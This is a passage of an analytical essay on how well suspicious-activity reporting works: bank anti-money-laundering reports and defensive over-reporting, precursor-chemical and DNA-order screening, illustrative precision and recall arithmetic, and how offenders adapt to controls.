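| Above about $776,000 | Reports everyone | 1,000 | 2 |

The upper limit comes from the customers who don't look suspicious. Each has a 4 in 788 chance of being a launderer, and the police investigate 20 in 788 of them if the bank doesn't report them. The bank therefore has about a 1 in 7,760 chance of a fine for each one it doesn't report. With a $1 million fine, the expected loss is $129, so a $100 report is cheaper.

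Between $26,000 and $101,000, the model has no stable outcome. If the bank doesn't monitor, the police investigate customers at random and find enough launderers to make monitoring worthwhile. Once the bank starts reporting, the police investigate fewer of the unreported customers, so monitoring is no longer worthwhile.

In practice, some suspicions are stronger than others, so a bank under growing pressure would probably gradually start reporting weaker ones. If it reported 500 customers, including 18 of the launderers, its reports would cover more launderers than before, but the same 100 investigations would find only about 3.3 of them.

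Takáts also applies the argument to manufacturers, who can be sued for leaving out a warning but not for printing too many, so they print so many that customers stop reading them. The argument would also apply to AI companies if a law punished them only for failing to report dangerous users.

### Lower fines and a charge for reporting

Takáts's first remedy is to lower the fines. He also suggests a safe harbour, a period in which regulators promise not to fine banks that report well. His model implies regulators should err on the low side if they are unsure of the right fine, which goes against the usual instinct to punish harder when a crime matters more.

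He also proposes charging banks a fee for each report. Every weak report makes the others less informative, and a fee would make the bank pay for some of that damage. In the example, a $50 fee would raise the cost of a report to $150. With a $1 million fine, the bank would go back to reporting only the suspicious customers. The government could return the money to the banking industry, since the fee is meant to change behaviour, not to raise revenue.

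Takáts's most surprising conclusion is that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. When the harm is greater, the government investigates more, including customers whom nobody reported. The bank is then more likely to be fined for missing a launderer, so the same fine puts more pressure on it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government increased both investigations and fines, which he thinks may have backfired.

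His evidence comes from American trends. FinCEN's fines for neglecting reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The annual number of reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Yet federal prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, FinCEN worried that banks had decided to "file more reports, regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

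These trends fit the model, but they are weak evidence that defensive reporting caused the decline. Prosecutors may have changed their priorities after 2001. Takáts counts only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so he may miss drug convictions that a bank's report helped to secure. The timing also fits poorly, because FinCEN began to fine banks only in 2002, three years after prosecutions peaked, although total fines under the money-laundering laws had already risen sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Finally, he has to assume that the amount of laundering stayed about the same, but nobody can measure that amount well.

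### Italian banks after an inspection

A better test would compare banks that came under pressure with similar banks that didn't. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) does this for 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013. The authorities inspected 325 of them during that time, and 192 of the inspections led to disciplinary action, from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine.

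The researchers used a difference-in-differences design. They measured how much each inspected bank's reporting changed after its inspection and subtracted the change at uninspected banks over the same period. This removes lasting differences between the banks and trends that affected all of them. In their preferred version, they also gave more weight to uninspected banks that resembled the inspected ones in characteristics such as size, region and past reporting.

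Inspected banks filed about 18% more reports than they otherwise would have, or 3.6 more per quarter. The financial intelligence unit gave about half of the extra reports a high risk rating, whereas most should have been poor if they had been mainly defensive. Banks filed about 1.7 more high-rated reports per quarter and 1.6 more low-rated ones, so the overall mix hardly changed.

The increase came mainly from banks that faced disciplinary action, which added about four reports per quarter. An inspection alone had no clear effect. Banks therefore responded to the threat of punishment, as Takáts predicts, but the quality of their reports didn't fall.

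The banks' own risk ratings changed more than the agency's did. After an inspection, banks filed about 17% more reports that they rated high-risk, but only 7% more that they rated low-risk. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have sincerely believed they had become better at spotting risk, or may have wanted to look as if they had.

This is the best evidence against a simple version of the crying-wolf theory, but it has limits. The authorities didn't choose banks for inspection at random, so they may have picked banks whose reporting was about to change anyway. The study measures effects soon after an inspection, and it measures quality by the agency's rating, which doesn't show whether a customer was guilty. The researchers also worked for the Bank of Italy, which carried out many of the inspections and houses the financial intelligence unit.

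The results also don't contradict Takáts's full model, in which pressure improves reporting until fines become too high. Half of the quarterly observations in the Italian data show two reports or fewer, so many of these banks may have been reporting too little. American banks face far higher fines and could still be reporting too much.

### Italian reports after a change in the rules

Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, reached a less favourable conclusion about an earlier period. In 2009, Italy tried to reduce useless reports by replacing fixed reporting criteria with a risk-based approach, which asked banks to use their own judgement. The researchers studied Italian provinces from 2009 to 2012 and concluded that banks had started to report on weaker evidence.

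Their most direct evidence is the share of analysed reports that the financial intelligence unit dismissed:

| Year | Share of analysed reports dismissed |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 7.5% |
| 2009 | 20.7% |
| 2010 | 13.1% |
| 2011 | 4.0% |
| 2012 | 5.4% |

The rise in 2009 and 2010 fits the crying-wolf theory, but the later fall doesn't. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues attribute the fall to the agency's new computer system, which helped it process a large backlog. If they are right, the dismissal rate depends on how the agency works as well as on what banks send.

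Their statistical analysis doesn't settle the question. Nobody can directly observe how much evidence banks required before reporting, so the analysis used the number of reports relative to the number of crimes that typically produce dirty money, such as drug trafficking. It treated a higher ratio as a sign of a lower threshold for reporting, and found that a lower threshold went with more reports. But this result is close to automatic, because the number of reports is part of both measures.

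A more serious problem is that the researchers say a higher threshold went with less laundering, but their results table shows that it went with more. Under the rules they set out in advance, that would mean banks' threshold is above the level that best deters laundering, but they conclude that it is at or below that level. They also had no data on launderers whom banks missed, so their conclusion that banks missed fewer of them comes only from their theory.

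The study is reasonable evidence that the quality of reports fell for a year or two after the reform. It doesn't show a lasting decline, and Gara and colleagues' results for 2012 and 2013 suggest there wasn't one.

### The Dutch exception

In 2005, the Netherlands also moved to a risk-based system, but banks there sent fewer reports afterwards. According to Unger and van Waarden, reports from all sources except money transfer businesses fell from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007. In the United States, reports from banks and similar institutions rose from 163,000 in 2000 to 649,000 in 2007.

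The Dutch reports also seemed to be useful. The country's financial intelligence unit judged 48% of the banks' reports in 2007 to be suspicious enough to pass on. Money laundering convictions rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007. The Dutch per capita conviction rate was about five times the American one.

Unger and van Waarden attribute this to Dutch banks having less to fear. The maximum fine for failing to report was €150,000, and prosecutors settled most cases for between €175 and €11,250. Dutch regulators preferred advice to punishment and worked out the reporting criteria with the banking industry. American banks faced heavier fines and a more hostile legal system, so they had more reason to protect themselves. Unger and van Waarden therefore doubt that the United States could easily adopt Takáts's remedy, because harsh penalties are part of its wider legal culture.

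The comparison supports Takáts but can't isolate the effect of fines. In 2005, the Dutch also raised one of the thresholds for automatic reports by banks from €10,000 to €15,000, which alone would have reduced the number of reports. The comparison leaves out money transfer businesses, which made 88% of all Dutch reports in 2007. With them included, the total rose that year from 172,873 to 214,040, largely because two big companies had joined the system. The American conviction figures cover only federal courts.

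Dutch reports may have looked better partly because the agency had more information and could compare them with police files, tax records, social security data and bank accounts. Buying expensive jewellery, for example, is more suspicious when the buyer has a low income. These records help the agency pick out the useful reports, but they also give officials a detailed view of many innocent people's finances.

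The Dutch seemed to have avoided this problem in 2007, but their low numbers didn't last. DNB, the Dutch central bank (not the Norwegian bank with the same initials), later wrote that banks had stepped up their compliance efforts and that their reports had "risen sharply". In 2022, it called for a more risk-based approach to focus this work better, according to Vixio's *The Fight Against Money Laundering Needs More Focus, Acknowledges DNB* (2022).

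### Searching old reports

Takáts assumes that the government learns nothing from a report except that the bank was suspicious. Real reports contain names, account numbers and a description of what happened, and American investigators can search FinCEN's database for these details years later.

Suppose the café's bank files a report that mentions payments to a company abroad, and nobody opens a case. Two years later, detectives investigating a drug gang come across the same company, search the filed reports for its name and find the café. The bank's original suspicion may have been weak, but its report led the detectives to an account they might otherwise never have found.

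Analysts can also combine reports to find patterns that no single bank could see. In September 2026, FinCEN published an analysis of 33,904 reports about online investment scams run from abroad. The reports described about $12.7 billion of suspicious activity, according to Morrison Foerster. That total reflects what banks suspected, not proven fraud, but it gives investigators an overall view of the problem.

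This is a good defence of filing many reports when investigators already have a name to search for. They often do, since most of the US tax agency's criminal investigations begin with something other than a report. The defence is weaker when the police need banks to tell them about criminals they don't yet know, because someone has to choose which reports to read first, and weak reports make that choice harder.

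More reporting can also make searching the database less useful. Suppose 60% of launderers and 2% of other people appear in it. A launderer is then 30 times as likely to appear as someone else, so a match has a likelihood ratio of 30. If banks report ten times as many innocent people, or 20%, and catch 80% of launderers by doing so, the ratio falls to 4. The details of a report may still help detectives, but they learn much less from the mere fact that a bank reported someone.

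### Customers who did nothing wrong

Defensive reporting also harms innocent customers. Takáts's measure of social welfare leaves out this harm, though it includes the harm from laundering and the costs of monitoring, reporting and investigation. Anyone can be reported by mistake. Takáts mentions that a bank wrongly reported Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate, for money laundering.

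American banks aren't allowed to tell customers about a report, so the café owner can't correct a mistake in it. The owner may notice only that a payment is late, or that the bank has restricted or closed the account. Closing the account can make commercial sense for the bank even if the owner is probably innocent, because a small business brings in limited profit, while every new alert takes staff time and adds to the risk of a fine. Without the account, the owner may be unable to pay suppliers or staff.

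Regulators have tried to make this process less secretive. On 2 September 2026, FinCEN and the federal banking agencies issued a joint statement, which didn't change the law, reminding banks that the law forbids them to reveal a report but allows them to discuss the facts behind it. A bank may ask the café owner where the cash came from. It may also say that a delay, restriction or closure could be connected to suspected fraud. Asking early about the café's summer trade could prevent a pointless report.

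Harm to innocent customers can even weaken deterrence. In dalla Pellegrina and colleagues' model, a person who considers laundering money compares two risks: the chance of a report if guilty and the chance of a report if innocent. With *w* for the extra profit from laundering and *S* for the expected penalty that follows a report, the person launders when

$$w > S \times (\text{recall} - \text{false positive rate})$$

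If banks report 80% of launderers and 20% of innocent customers, staying honest reduces the chance of a report by 60 percentage points. If they report everybody, staying honest makes no difference to that chance, so reporting deters no one. The model exaggerates this effect by treating every report as leading to the same expected penalty. Courts rarely punish innocent people because of a bank's report, but banks can close innocent customers' accounts without a trial.

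### The American reform of 2026

In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a rule that would change how regulators judge banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. FinCEN (2026) says it wants to move away from a "check-the-box" exercise and let banks put more resources into higher-risk customers and activities. Bank regulators would have to consult FinCEN before taking certain actions against a bank over its programme.

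The proposal separates whether a bank has established a proper programme from whether it carries that programme out. Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) describes the aim as effectiveness rather than mere technical compliance. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), if a bank's programme is properly designed, regulators would focus serious action on material failures to carry it out. An isolated mistake would be less likely to lead to a penalty.

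This resembles Takáts's first remedy. A bank that expected regulators to forgive a single missed launderer would have less reason to report the café owner just in case. But none of the proposal's main changes would make a useless report more expensive. Banks would also still face large penalties for serious failures, and a cautious bank might worry that regulators would treat several missed reports as proof of a serious failure. The reform could reduce defensive reporting, but only if banks believe that examiners will behave differently.

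FinCEN's rule doesn't appear to be in force yet. The public comment period ended on 9 June 2026. Three other federal agencies had proposed matching rules in April, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. In late October, Morrison Foerster still described all the rules as proposals. If FinCEN adopts its rule unchanged, it will take effect 12 months after the final version comes out, according to the consultancy K2 Integrity (2026).

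*FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a different proposal, which FinCEN announced in November, on the checks that banks make on the owners of companies. It isn't the final version of the April rule.

### If AI agents write the reports

AI agents could increase the number of reports, because an agent that collects the transactions and drafts the description could reduce hours of work to a few minutes of checking. In 2006, Takáts warned more generally that new technology might lower the cost of reporting and lead banks to raise too many false alarms. He proposed introducing a reporting fee or increasing an existing one.

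In the example with 1,000 customers, suppose the bank is fined $300,000 for each launderer it misses. When a report costs $100, the bank reports only the 212 suspicious customers. If agents cut the cost to $10 and nothing else changes, the bank will report everyone unless the fine drops below about $78,000. At $5 per report, any fine high enough to make the bank monitor its customers would also make it report all of them.

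But agents might also improve the monitoring itself. If they raised recall to 90% and cut the false positive rate to 10%, a bank facing the $300,000 fine would again report selectively, even at $10 per report. It would report 116 customers, and the police would find about 14 of the 20 launderers. The danger is greatest if banks use AI mainly to write reports faster rather than to check whether their suspicions are justified.

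## What does screening of precursor sales do differently?

A bank has to search for launderers among all its customers. Sellers of explosives precursors have an easier task, because European law bars most private customers from buying the most dangerous products. People who still try to buy them, without a licence or a business reason, are much more likely to be malicious than ordinary shoppers. But such a ban works only for products the public can do without. Also, nobody has published the figures needed to check how often sellers' suspicions are right.

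### Who can buy what

The European Union's regulation has two lists of nine chemicals each. Private customers may not buy, possess or use chemicals on the first list above set concentrations. Governments may license private use of four of these nine, including nitromethane, which hobbyists burn in model aircraft engines. An applicant must show a need for the chemical. The authority considers whether a weaker or different product would do, how the applicant will store the chemical and whether the applicant has a criminal record anywhere in the EU. It must refuse if it has reasonable grounds to doubt the applicant's purpose.

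A licence lasts up to three years. At each sale, the seller checks it against proof of identity and writes on it how much the customer bought, so the next seller can see earlier purchases.

Most governments have chosen not to issue licences. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025), which covers the 27 member states and Norway, records a ban in 17 countries and licences for at least one chemical in eight, and names only the national law for the other three. Few people seem to want the products. Under the previous rules, which applied from 2014, fewer than 1,000 people in the EU had applied for a licence by 2018, and fewer than 500 had received one. Authorities often refused because a weaker product would work.

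Anyone can buy the chemicals on the second list, such as acetone, the solvent in many nail varnish removers. Sellers must report suspicious purchases of chemicals on either list, as well as thefts and significant disappearances.

Businesses may buy restricted chemicals if they need them for their work. Some attackers had obtained such chemicals by falsely claiming a professional use, so sellers now have to check. They ask the person placing the order for proof of identity, the company's trade, address and registration number, and the intended use. Then they judge whether the use fits the trade. A company that maintains swimming pools has an obvious reason to buy strong hydrogen peroxide, but a translation agency doesn't.

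The seller can skip these questions for a customer who answered them within the past year, unless the new order is significantly different. The European Commission's *Guidelines for the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2020) give examples such as a much larger order with no logical explanation and a change of delivery address. The guidelines also warn that a student may know a university's address and tax number without having permission to buy anything for it.

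### What counts as suspicious

European Union law requires sellers to take account of "all relevant factors" when judging whether there are reasonable grounds for suspecting that a product is meant for illegal explosives. This test is narrower than the American test for banks, which also covers dealings with no apparent lawful purpose. The European Commission's guidelines apply the EU test more broadly, to any purchase that "deviates from ordinary expectations or interactions", as many innocent purchases do.

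The guidelines ask sellers to notice customers who:

- can't or won't explain what the product is for
- don't know how people normally use or handle it
- want an unusual amount, combination or strength, or refuse a weaker product that would be good enough
- won't prove their identity
- insist on an unusual method of payment, packaging or delivery
- seem nervous, avoid questions or aren't a usual type of customer

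A single one of these signs can be enough for a report, but it doesn't automatically oblige the seller to make one. The Commission shares a further part of this guidance only with an expert committee, presumably so that people can't use it to avoid suspicion.

Most of these signs also fit beginners. Someone new to a hobby may not know the product, may struggle to explain the purchase and may be embarrassed by questions. The last sign is especially risky, because staff could apply it to customers with an unfamiliar accent or appearance. The guidelines say that sellers must not use the signs in a discriminatory way.

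Suppose that 40% of plotters and 4% of innocent customers can't explain what they want a product for, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. If unfamiliarity with the product also had a likelihood ratio of 10, and the two signs were independent, seeing both would multiply the odds that a customer is a plotter by 100. But the signs aren't independent, because a beginner will often show both. The second sign therefore adds much less than the first.

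A shop assistant can question the customer before the sale, while a bank's analyst usually sees only a list of payments. A gardener who explains which plants need the fertiliser removes most of the doubt in a few seconds. If doubt remains, the seller may refuse the sale but doesn't have to, for example if staff are afraid of the customer. Either way, the seller must report to a national contact point, usually part of the police, within 24 hours of deciding that the purchase is suspicious.

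### How a restriction changes the base rate

Suppose, using invented numbers, 100,000 people a year buy a product and five of them want to make explosives. Sellers notice suspicious behaviour in 60% of the plotters and 1% of the innocent customers. They report three plotters and about 1,000 innocent people, so their precision is 0.3%.

The government then bars the public from buying the product without a licence. Of the 99,995 innocent customers, 99,000 switch to a weaker version and 900 get a licence. The other 95 haven't heard about the rule and try to buy the product anyway. Two of the plotters give up or look for something else, and three still try to buy the product. Sellers now face 98 unexplained attempts, three of them by plotters. The base rate in this group is about 3%, about 600 times the earlier rate.

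| Situation | Innocent customers | Plotters | Plotters reported, on average | Innocent customers reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free sale | 99,995 | 5 | 3 | about 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Attempts without a licence, same error rates | 95 | 3 | 1.8 | about 1 | 65% |
| Attempts without a licence, false positive rate of 20% | 95 | 3 | 1.8 | 19 | 9% |

The last row is more realistic than the second because innocent people who try to buy a restricted product are likely to seem confused, and some will argue with the shop assistant. Sellers will therefore suspect a larger share of them than of ordinary shoppers. Precision is still about 30 times higher than under free sale.

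Sellers could even report all 98 people without judging anyone's behaviour, and this would identify all three plotters. Under free sale, sellers needed about 1,000 reports to identify three.

The gain depends on how many innocent people keep trying to buy the product. If 5,000 of them hadn't heard about the rule, the base rate among the unexplained attempts would be 0.06%, only about 12 times higher than under free sale. A government can therefore make reports more useful by telling the public about a restriction, or by getting shops to take the product off their shelves.

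In the realistic case, sellers report fewer plotters under the restriction than under free sale, but all three plotters who ask for the product leave without it. Preventing a sale doesn't require anyone to infer intent correctly. However, the police may learn less about the two plotters who went elsewhere, and a plotter with a convincing story might get a licence.

None of this helps much with the second list. Too many people need acetone for a government to license every buyer, so malicious buyers remain a tiny share of the total, and spotting them depends entirely on the seller's judgement. An AI company that limited certain capabilities to verified professionals would face the same problem, since some dangerous questions are also very common.

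### Drug precursors and dishonest traders

Licensing works less well when the danger comes from people inside the licensed trade. For drug precursors, two other EU regulations set strict conditions on trade within the EU and with other countries. Companies that handle the most important chemicals must register or hold a licence, check their customers, and report suspicious transactions.

The European Commission's *Evaluation of the EU drug precursors regulations* (2020) found that these rules had mostly stopped drug makers from obtaining the main ingredients of synthetic drugs from lawful traders. But the makers had switched to substitutes that the rules did not cover. The evaluation also concluded that the controls on solvents and other bulk chemicals had not been effective. Industry produces such large volumes of these chemicals that a few careless or corrupt companies can supply all the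 illegal laboratories, even if every other company obeys the law.

Heroin makers need acetic anhydride, but the European Commission estimates that they require an amount equal to only about 0.01% of the volume lawfully manufactured and traded. This figure doesn't give the base rate of dishonest customers, because a single one could account for a large part of the illegal volume. In 2013, the EU began to require companies that use the chemical, as well as those that sell it, to register, but authorities continued to find diverted supplies. Registration makes an unregistered buyer stand out, but does little to expose a registered company that sells to traffickers.

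The evaluation also shows why police successes are hard to interpret. If customs officers seize more precursors, they may have become better at finding them, or traffickers may be moving more. The number of suspicious transactions that companies report is also hard to interpret. It varied greatly between member states, but so did the size of their chemical industries and the drugs that criminals produced there.

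The EU is considering stronger controls. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors* (2026) describes a plan to put trade inside and outside the EU under one law. Two committees of the European Parliament backed draft rules by 85 votes to four in November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026). Online marketplaces would have to verify a seller's authorisation before a listing appears. This check would come earlier and rely on a document, so the marketplace wouldn't have to guess what a buyer intends.

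### How many reports are right?

There is no published precision figure for reports of suspicious purchases of explosives precursors in the EU. The EU regulation requires governments to send the European Commission annual figures on suspicious transactions, thefts, licences and inspections, but the Commission's public page on the law contains none of them. The Commission was supposed to evaluate the regulation by 2 February 2026, but in September 2026 the page still listed the evaluation as under way.

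Governments have to count the reports they receive, but the regulation doesn't require them to say how many led to an investigation or how many buyers were planning an attack. Publishing the annual figures therefore wouldn't show the precision of the reports. Britain has a similar system under the Poisons Act 1972. The Home Office's public guidance explains how sellers can report a suspicious purchase but doesn't give a precision figure either.

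The few older numbers are small. In the first years of the previous European rules, one country of five million people recorded close to 150 suspicious transactions, thefts and disappearances, or fewer than ten a year per million inhabitants. Most of these reports came from public authorities and the police rather than shops. By comparison, American banks and other financial firms file about 14,000 suspicious activity reports a year per million inhabitants.

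People make far more payments than purchases of regulated chemicals, so the difference doesn't prove that shops report too little. It does suggest that shops rarely report innocent customers. Suppose a country's shops sell a million regulated products a year and file 40 reports. Even if every report is wrong, the false positive rate per purchase is only 0.004%. But a shop that never reported anyone would have a rate of zero, so a low rate isn't evidence that shops are good at recognising plotters.

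Evidence about the effect on crime is mixed. One member state that had seen many attempts to misuse precursors reported that its annual police cases involving them fell by a third after the earlier rules took effect. Yet attacks with homemade explosives became more common in the EU as a whole after 2013, and deaths rose sharply in 2015 and 2016. Terrorism also depends on wars, recruitment and police work, so the rules may have prevented still more attacks, but nobody has a good estimate of what would have happened without them.

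### Why a shop may report too little

Banks have strong reasons to report too much, but shops that sell chemicals probably report too little, at least in some countries. Investigations after several attacks found that the attackers had bought their chemicals from ordinary shops or websites. Some countries used to let the public buy certain restricted chemicals if the seller recorded the buyer's name. Attackers sometimes gave their real names, and the records didn't reach the police in time to help. The 2019 regulation dropped the registration option.

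These cases show that sellers missed some plotters, but not what share they missed. There is stronger evidence that many sellers didn't know their duties. Market research in one member state found that a large number of retailers didn't realise they were selling explosives precursors. A hardware shop may stock thousands of products, and new employees may not know which contain a regulated chemical. The regulation now requires sellers to tell their staff which products these are and to be able to prove to an inspector that they have done so. But an employee who has never seen a real case still has to recognise one in a short conversation.

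Shops also have less to lose than banks. The regulation requires penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" but lets national governments set the amounts. Under the previous rules, these amounts varied widely, and some countries carried out few inspections.

Takáts's comparison of the cost of a report with the expected fine also applies to a shop. Suppose a report takes €20 of staff time, and a shop that fails to report a plotter has a 50% chance of a €5,000 fine. If a suspicious customer has a 0.3% chance of being a plotter, as under free sale in the example above, the expected fine is €7.50, so the shop saves money by not reporting. For someone who tries to buy a restricted product without a licence, the chance is about 3% and the expected fine is about €77, so reporting is cheaper. With a €50,000 fine, the shop would report both customers.

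Raising the fine could therefore correct underreporting, but a very high fine would give shops, like banks, a reason to report weak suspicions. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an online marketplace should not be liable for missing a suspicious transaction if it had appropriate and proportionate procedures for finding such transactions. This avoids part of the problem and is close to the safe harbour that Takáts proposed for banks.

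Marketplaces usually don't meet the buyer, and the seller may be a small business in another country. Some marketplaces weren't sure the previous rules applied to them. The current regulation explicitly covers them, and bol's *Explosives Precursors Act*, a notice from a Dutch marketplace to its sellers, explains that the platform must report suspicious transactions. However, the law doesn't require marketplaces to monitor everything on their sites.

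Automation could help sellers notice more. The European Commission suggests searching orders for the names of regulated chemicals, for worrying combinations and for repeated purchases by the same customer. It also recommends that sellers review past sales every week or month. With the right records, a computer can link one customer's visits to three branches, which a shop assistant can't do.

But automated searches would also produce many false alerts, as they do at banks, so the guidelines call for trained people to review the results. The guidelines also encourage sellers who report to the authorities to arrange for feedback on those reports, feedback that banks seldom get.

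Governments can measure more directly how often shops report suspicious behaviour by sending in mystery shoppers. At least one member state has regularly used them to check whether sellers obey the rules. If 100 mystery shoppers behave in a way that ought to cause suspicion and shops report 20 of them, the shops' recall for that kind of behaviour is about 20%. Real plotters may behave differently, so the test wouldn't measure the shops' recall for plotters in general.

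### Khalid Aldawsari

On 1 February 2011, a chemical supplier in North Carolina told the FBI about a suspicious order from Khalid Aldawsari, a 20-year-old Saudi student in Texas. The freight company that was supposed to receive the package also contacted the police. According to the US Department of Justice, the freight company suspected that the order wasn't for commercial use.

FBI agents searched Aldawsari's flat and read his emails. They found chemicals, equipment, notes on possible targets and a journal in which he wrote that he wanted to carry out an attack. In June 2012, a jury convicted him of attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction, and a judge later sentenced him to life in prison.

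This is the best kind of result a reporting system can produce. Two companies noticed a private person buying something that normally goes to laboratories and businesses, which allowed investigators to look for much stronger evidence. The companies' suspicions were not fully independent, because both came from the same order, but the second report still gave the police another reason to act quickly.

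The case doesn't show how often such suspicions are right. To calculate precision, we would need to know how many other customers American suppliers reported for similar reasons and how many of those were planning a crime. Press releases can't supply these numbers because they leave out most of the innocent customers.

It doesn't show recall either. Aldawsari had already bought other ingredients in December 2010, but the investigation began only with the February reports. Sellers may therefore catch a plotter even if they miss most of the plotter's purchases. If each purchase has an independent 20% chance of being noticed and reported, a plotter who makes three has a 49% chance of being reported at least once. To measure recall, we would also have to count the plotters no seller noticed, including those who later gave up, and nobody has a list of them.

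### Anders Breivik

On 22 July 2011, Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway, eight of them with a homemade bomb in Oslo. Months earlier, Norwegian customs had sent the country's security service a list of people who had bought from a Polish chemical company. The information came from Global Shield, an international customs operation that tracked trade in explosives precursors. Breivik was on the list because of a small purchase, and the service did not follow up in time.

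The official inquiry, the 22 July Commission, concluded in August 2012 that the security service could have learned about Breivik before the attack if it had worked better and had a broader focus. But the commission found no basis for saying that the service could and should have prevented the attack.

At the time, Breivik was one name among dozens, and a small purchase was weak evidence, so the warning looks obvious only in hindsight. If the list had 50 names and he was the only one planning an attack, its precision would have been 2%. In a country of five million people, that would be a very good lead. Each person on the list would be about 100,000 times as likely to be the attacker as a randomly chosen resident, but 98% of them would still be innocent.

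We can't use that 2% to estimate the precision of such lists in general. People examined this list closely because an attacker turned out to be on it. Customs services may have sent many similar lists that contained no attackers, and including them would lower the precision. To estimate recall, we would need to know how many people bought chemicals for attacks without ever appearing on a list.

The case is more useful as evidence about what happens after an alert. Flagging the right person can achieve nothing if nobody has the time or a clear duty to check the alert. The Norwegian service failed to process even a short list in time, so reducing the number of false alerts isn't always enough.

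### Orders for controlled drugs

American law gives companies that supply addictive medicines a similar duty. Manufacturers and distributors must run a system that detects suspicious orders and must report them to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from a normal pattern. A separate law covers chemicals that criminals use to make drugs. Companies must report transactions involving extraordinary quantities, uncommon methods of payment or delivery, or other circumstances that suggest an illegal use.

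A distributor of medicines has better information than a hardware shop. Its customers are registered pharmacies, hospitals and doctors, and it can compare each order with past orders from the same customer and from similar ones. Even so, large companies have reported very little. According to the Department of Justice, the distributor McKesson filled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs from Colorado between June 2008 and May 2013 and reported 16 as suspicious, all related to one customer it had recently dropped. If only one order in a thousand had deserved a report, McKesson should have reported about 1,600.

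McKesson agreed to pay $150 million in 2017 to settle allegations that it had failed to report suspicious orders in several states. It had paid $13.25 million over similar allegations in 2008. Good data and a legal duty were evidently not enough to make the company report such orders. It earned money from each order it filled, and the large penalty came years after most of the sales.

### Orders for DNA

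Companies that make DNA to order have to consider whether a customer could use it to create a dangerous virus or toxin. They usually use software to compare the requested sequence with the genes of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a worrying match, staff look at who the customer is, where they work and whether the order makes sense for their research.

Many large providers follow a common protocol from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry association. In the United States, a 2024 government framework required federally funded researchers to buy from providers that screen orders, but in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require screening in the EU.

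A false alarm can be a harmless gene that the software mistakes for a dangerous one, or a dangerous gene that it correctly recognises in an order from a vaccine researcher. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's 100,000 orders contain a dangerous sequence, and one of those 1,000 comes from a customer who means harm. The software flags all 1,000 and another 500 by mistake. Two-thirds of the flagged orders then contain a dangerous sequence, but only one in 1,500 comes from a customer who means harm.

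Checking customers greatly reduces the number of orders to investigate. If staff can clear 99% of the innocent customers and don't clear the malicious one, 16 orders remain, including the malicious one, and the provider can investigate that many properly. As with business buyers of precursors, a real employer and a plausible purpose remove most of the doubt, although a dishonest scientist may have both.

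No one has published a precision figure for DNA screening as a test of intent. Providers also publish little about how often their software misidentifies a sequence, though this would be easier to measure because an expert can recheck the sequence. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell how much staff time false matches take.

A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested recall directly in a study published in 2024. With the FBI's approval, the team placed disguised orders for fragments of a pandemic virus. Of 38 providers, 36 shipped them, so recall for these orders was at most about 5%. The result applies only to orders disguised in this way, and providers may do much better with undisguised ones. But unlike the Aldawsari and Breivik cases, the test gives a failure rate that a provider can try to reduce and then measure again.

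## How do offenders adapt to being watched?

A detector's recall can fall even if nobody changes it, because offenders learn or guess what it flags. The MIT team disguised its DNA orders, as a real offender might. The best measurements of such adaptation come from research on drug precursors. Controls on these chemicals have sometimes badly disrupted a drug market, but producers have usually found ways around them within months or a few years.

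### Four ways to adapt

Offenders can split an activity so that each part looks ordinary. Between 2004 and 2006, many American states limited sales of cold medicines because people were using an ingredient in them to make methamphetamine, an illegal stimulant. Some buyers responded by going from shop to shop and buying the typical limit of two packages in each, according to WAMC's *Mexican Ice Replaces Home Cooked Meth in U.S* (2007).

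Offenders can also act through other people. When TD Bank pleaded guilty to US money-laundering charges in 2024, the Department of Justice described a network that had moved more than $470 million through the bank by depositing cash in accounts held in other names. Drug traffickers sometimes invent a company instead. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025) on drug precursors mentions shipments with fake company names and addresses. In both cases, the bank or customs office learns little about the offender by checking the name in the records.

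Offenders also replace controlled products with uncontrolled ones. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) describes how American methamphetamine producers did this. A 1988 law controlled their main ingredients as bulk powder but not in processed forms such as tablets. Later laws covered more products but exempted blister packs. After each change, producers switched to whatever was still uncontrolled, and eventually to ordinary cold medicines.

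Finally, offenders can move to a less watchful seller or country. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on the marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2018) cites reports of criminals looking for these chemicals in member states with more lenient restrictions, or online, where sellers didn't always apply the rules, but gives no figure for how many did so. These moves were one reason the Commission proposed the stricter common rules that the EU adopted in 2019.

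More evidence of such movement comes from the Czech Republic, which restricted pharmacy sales of methamphetamine ingredients in 2009. Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, found no resulting fall in arrests or non-fatal poisonings, but they did find that organised crime and foreign nationals had become more involved. Small local producers had dominated the market before the restrictions, and the trade apparently passed to groups that could get the ingredients from neighbouring countries.

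Better detection helps against some of these responses more than others. Splitting leaves traces in several sets of records, so shops or banks that pool their data may be able to connect them. But if the offender has gone to another country, the original seller has no records to search.

### Two studies of methamphetamine

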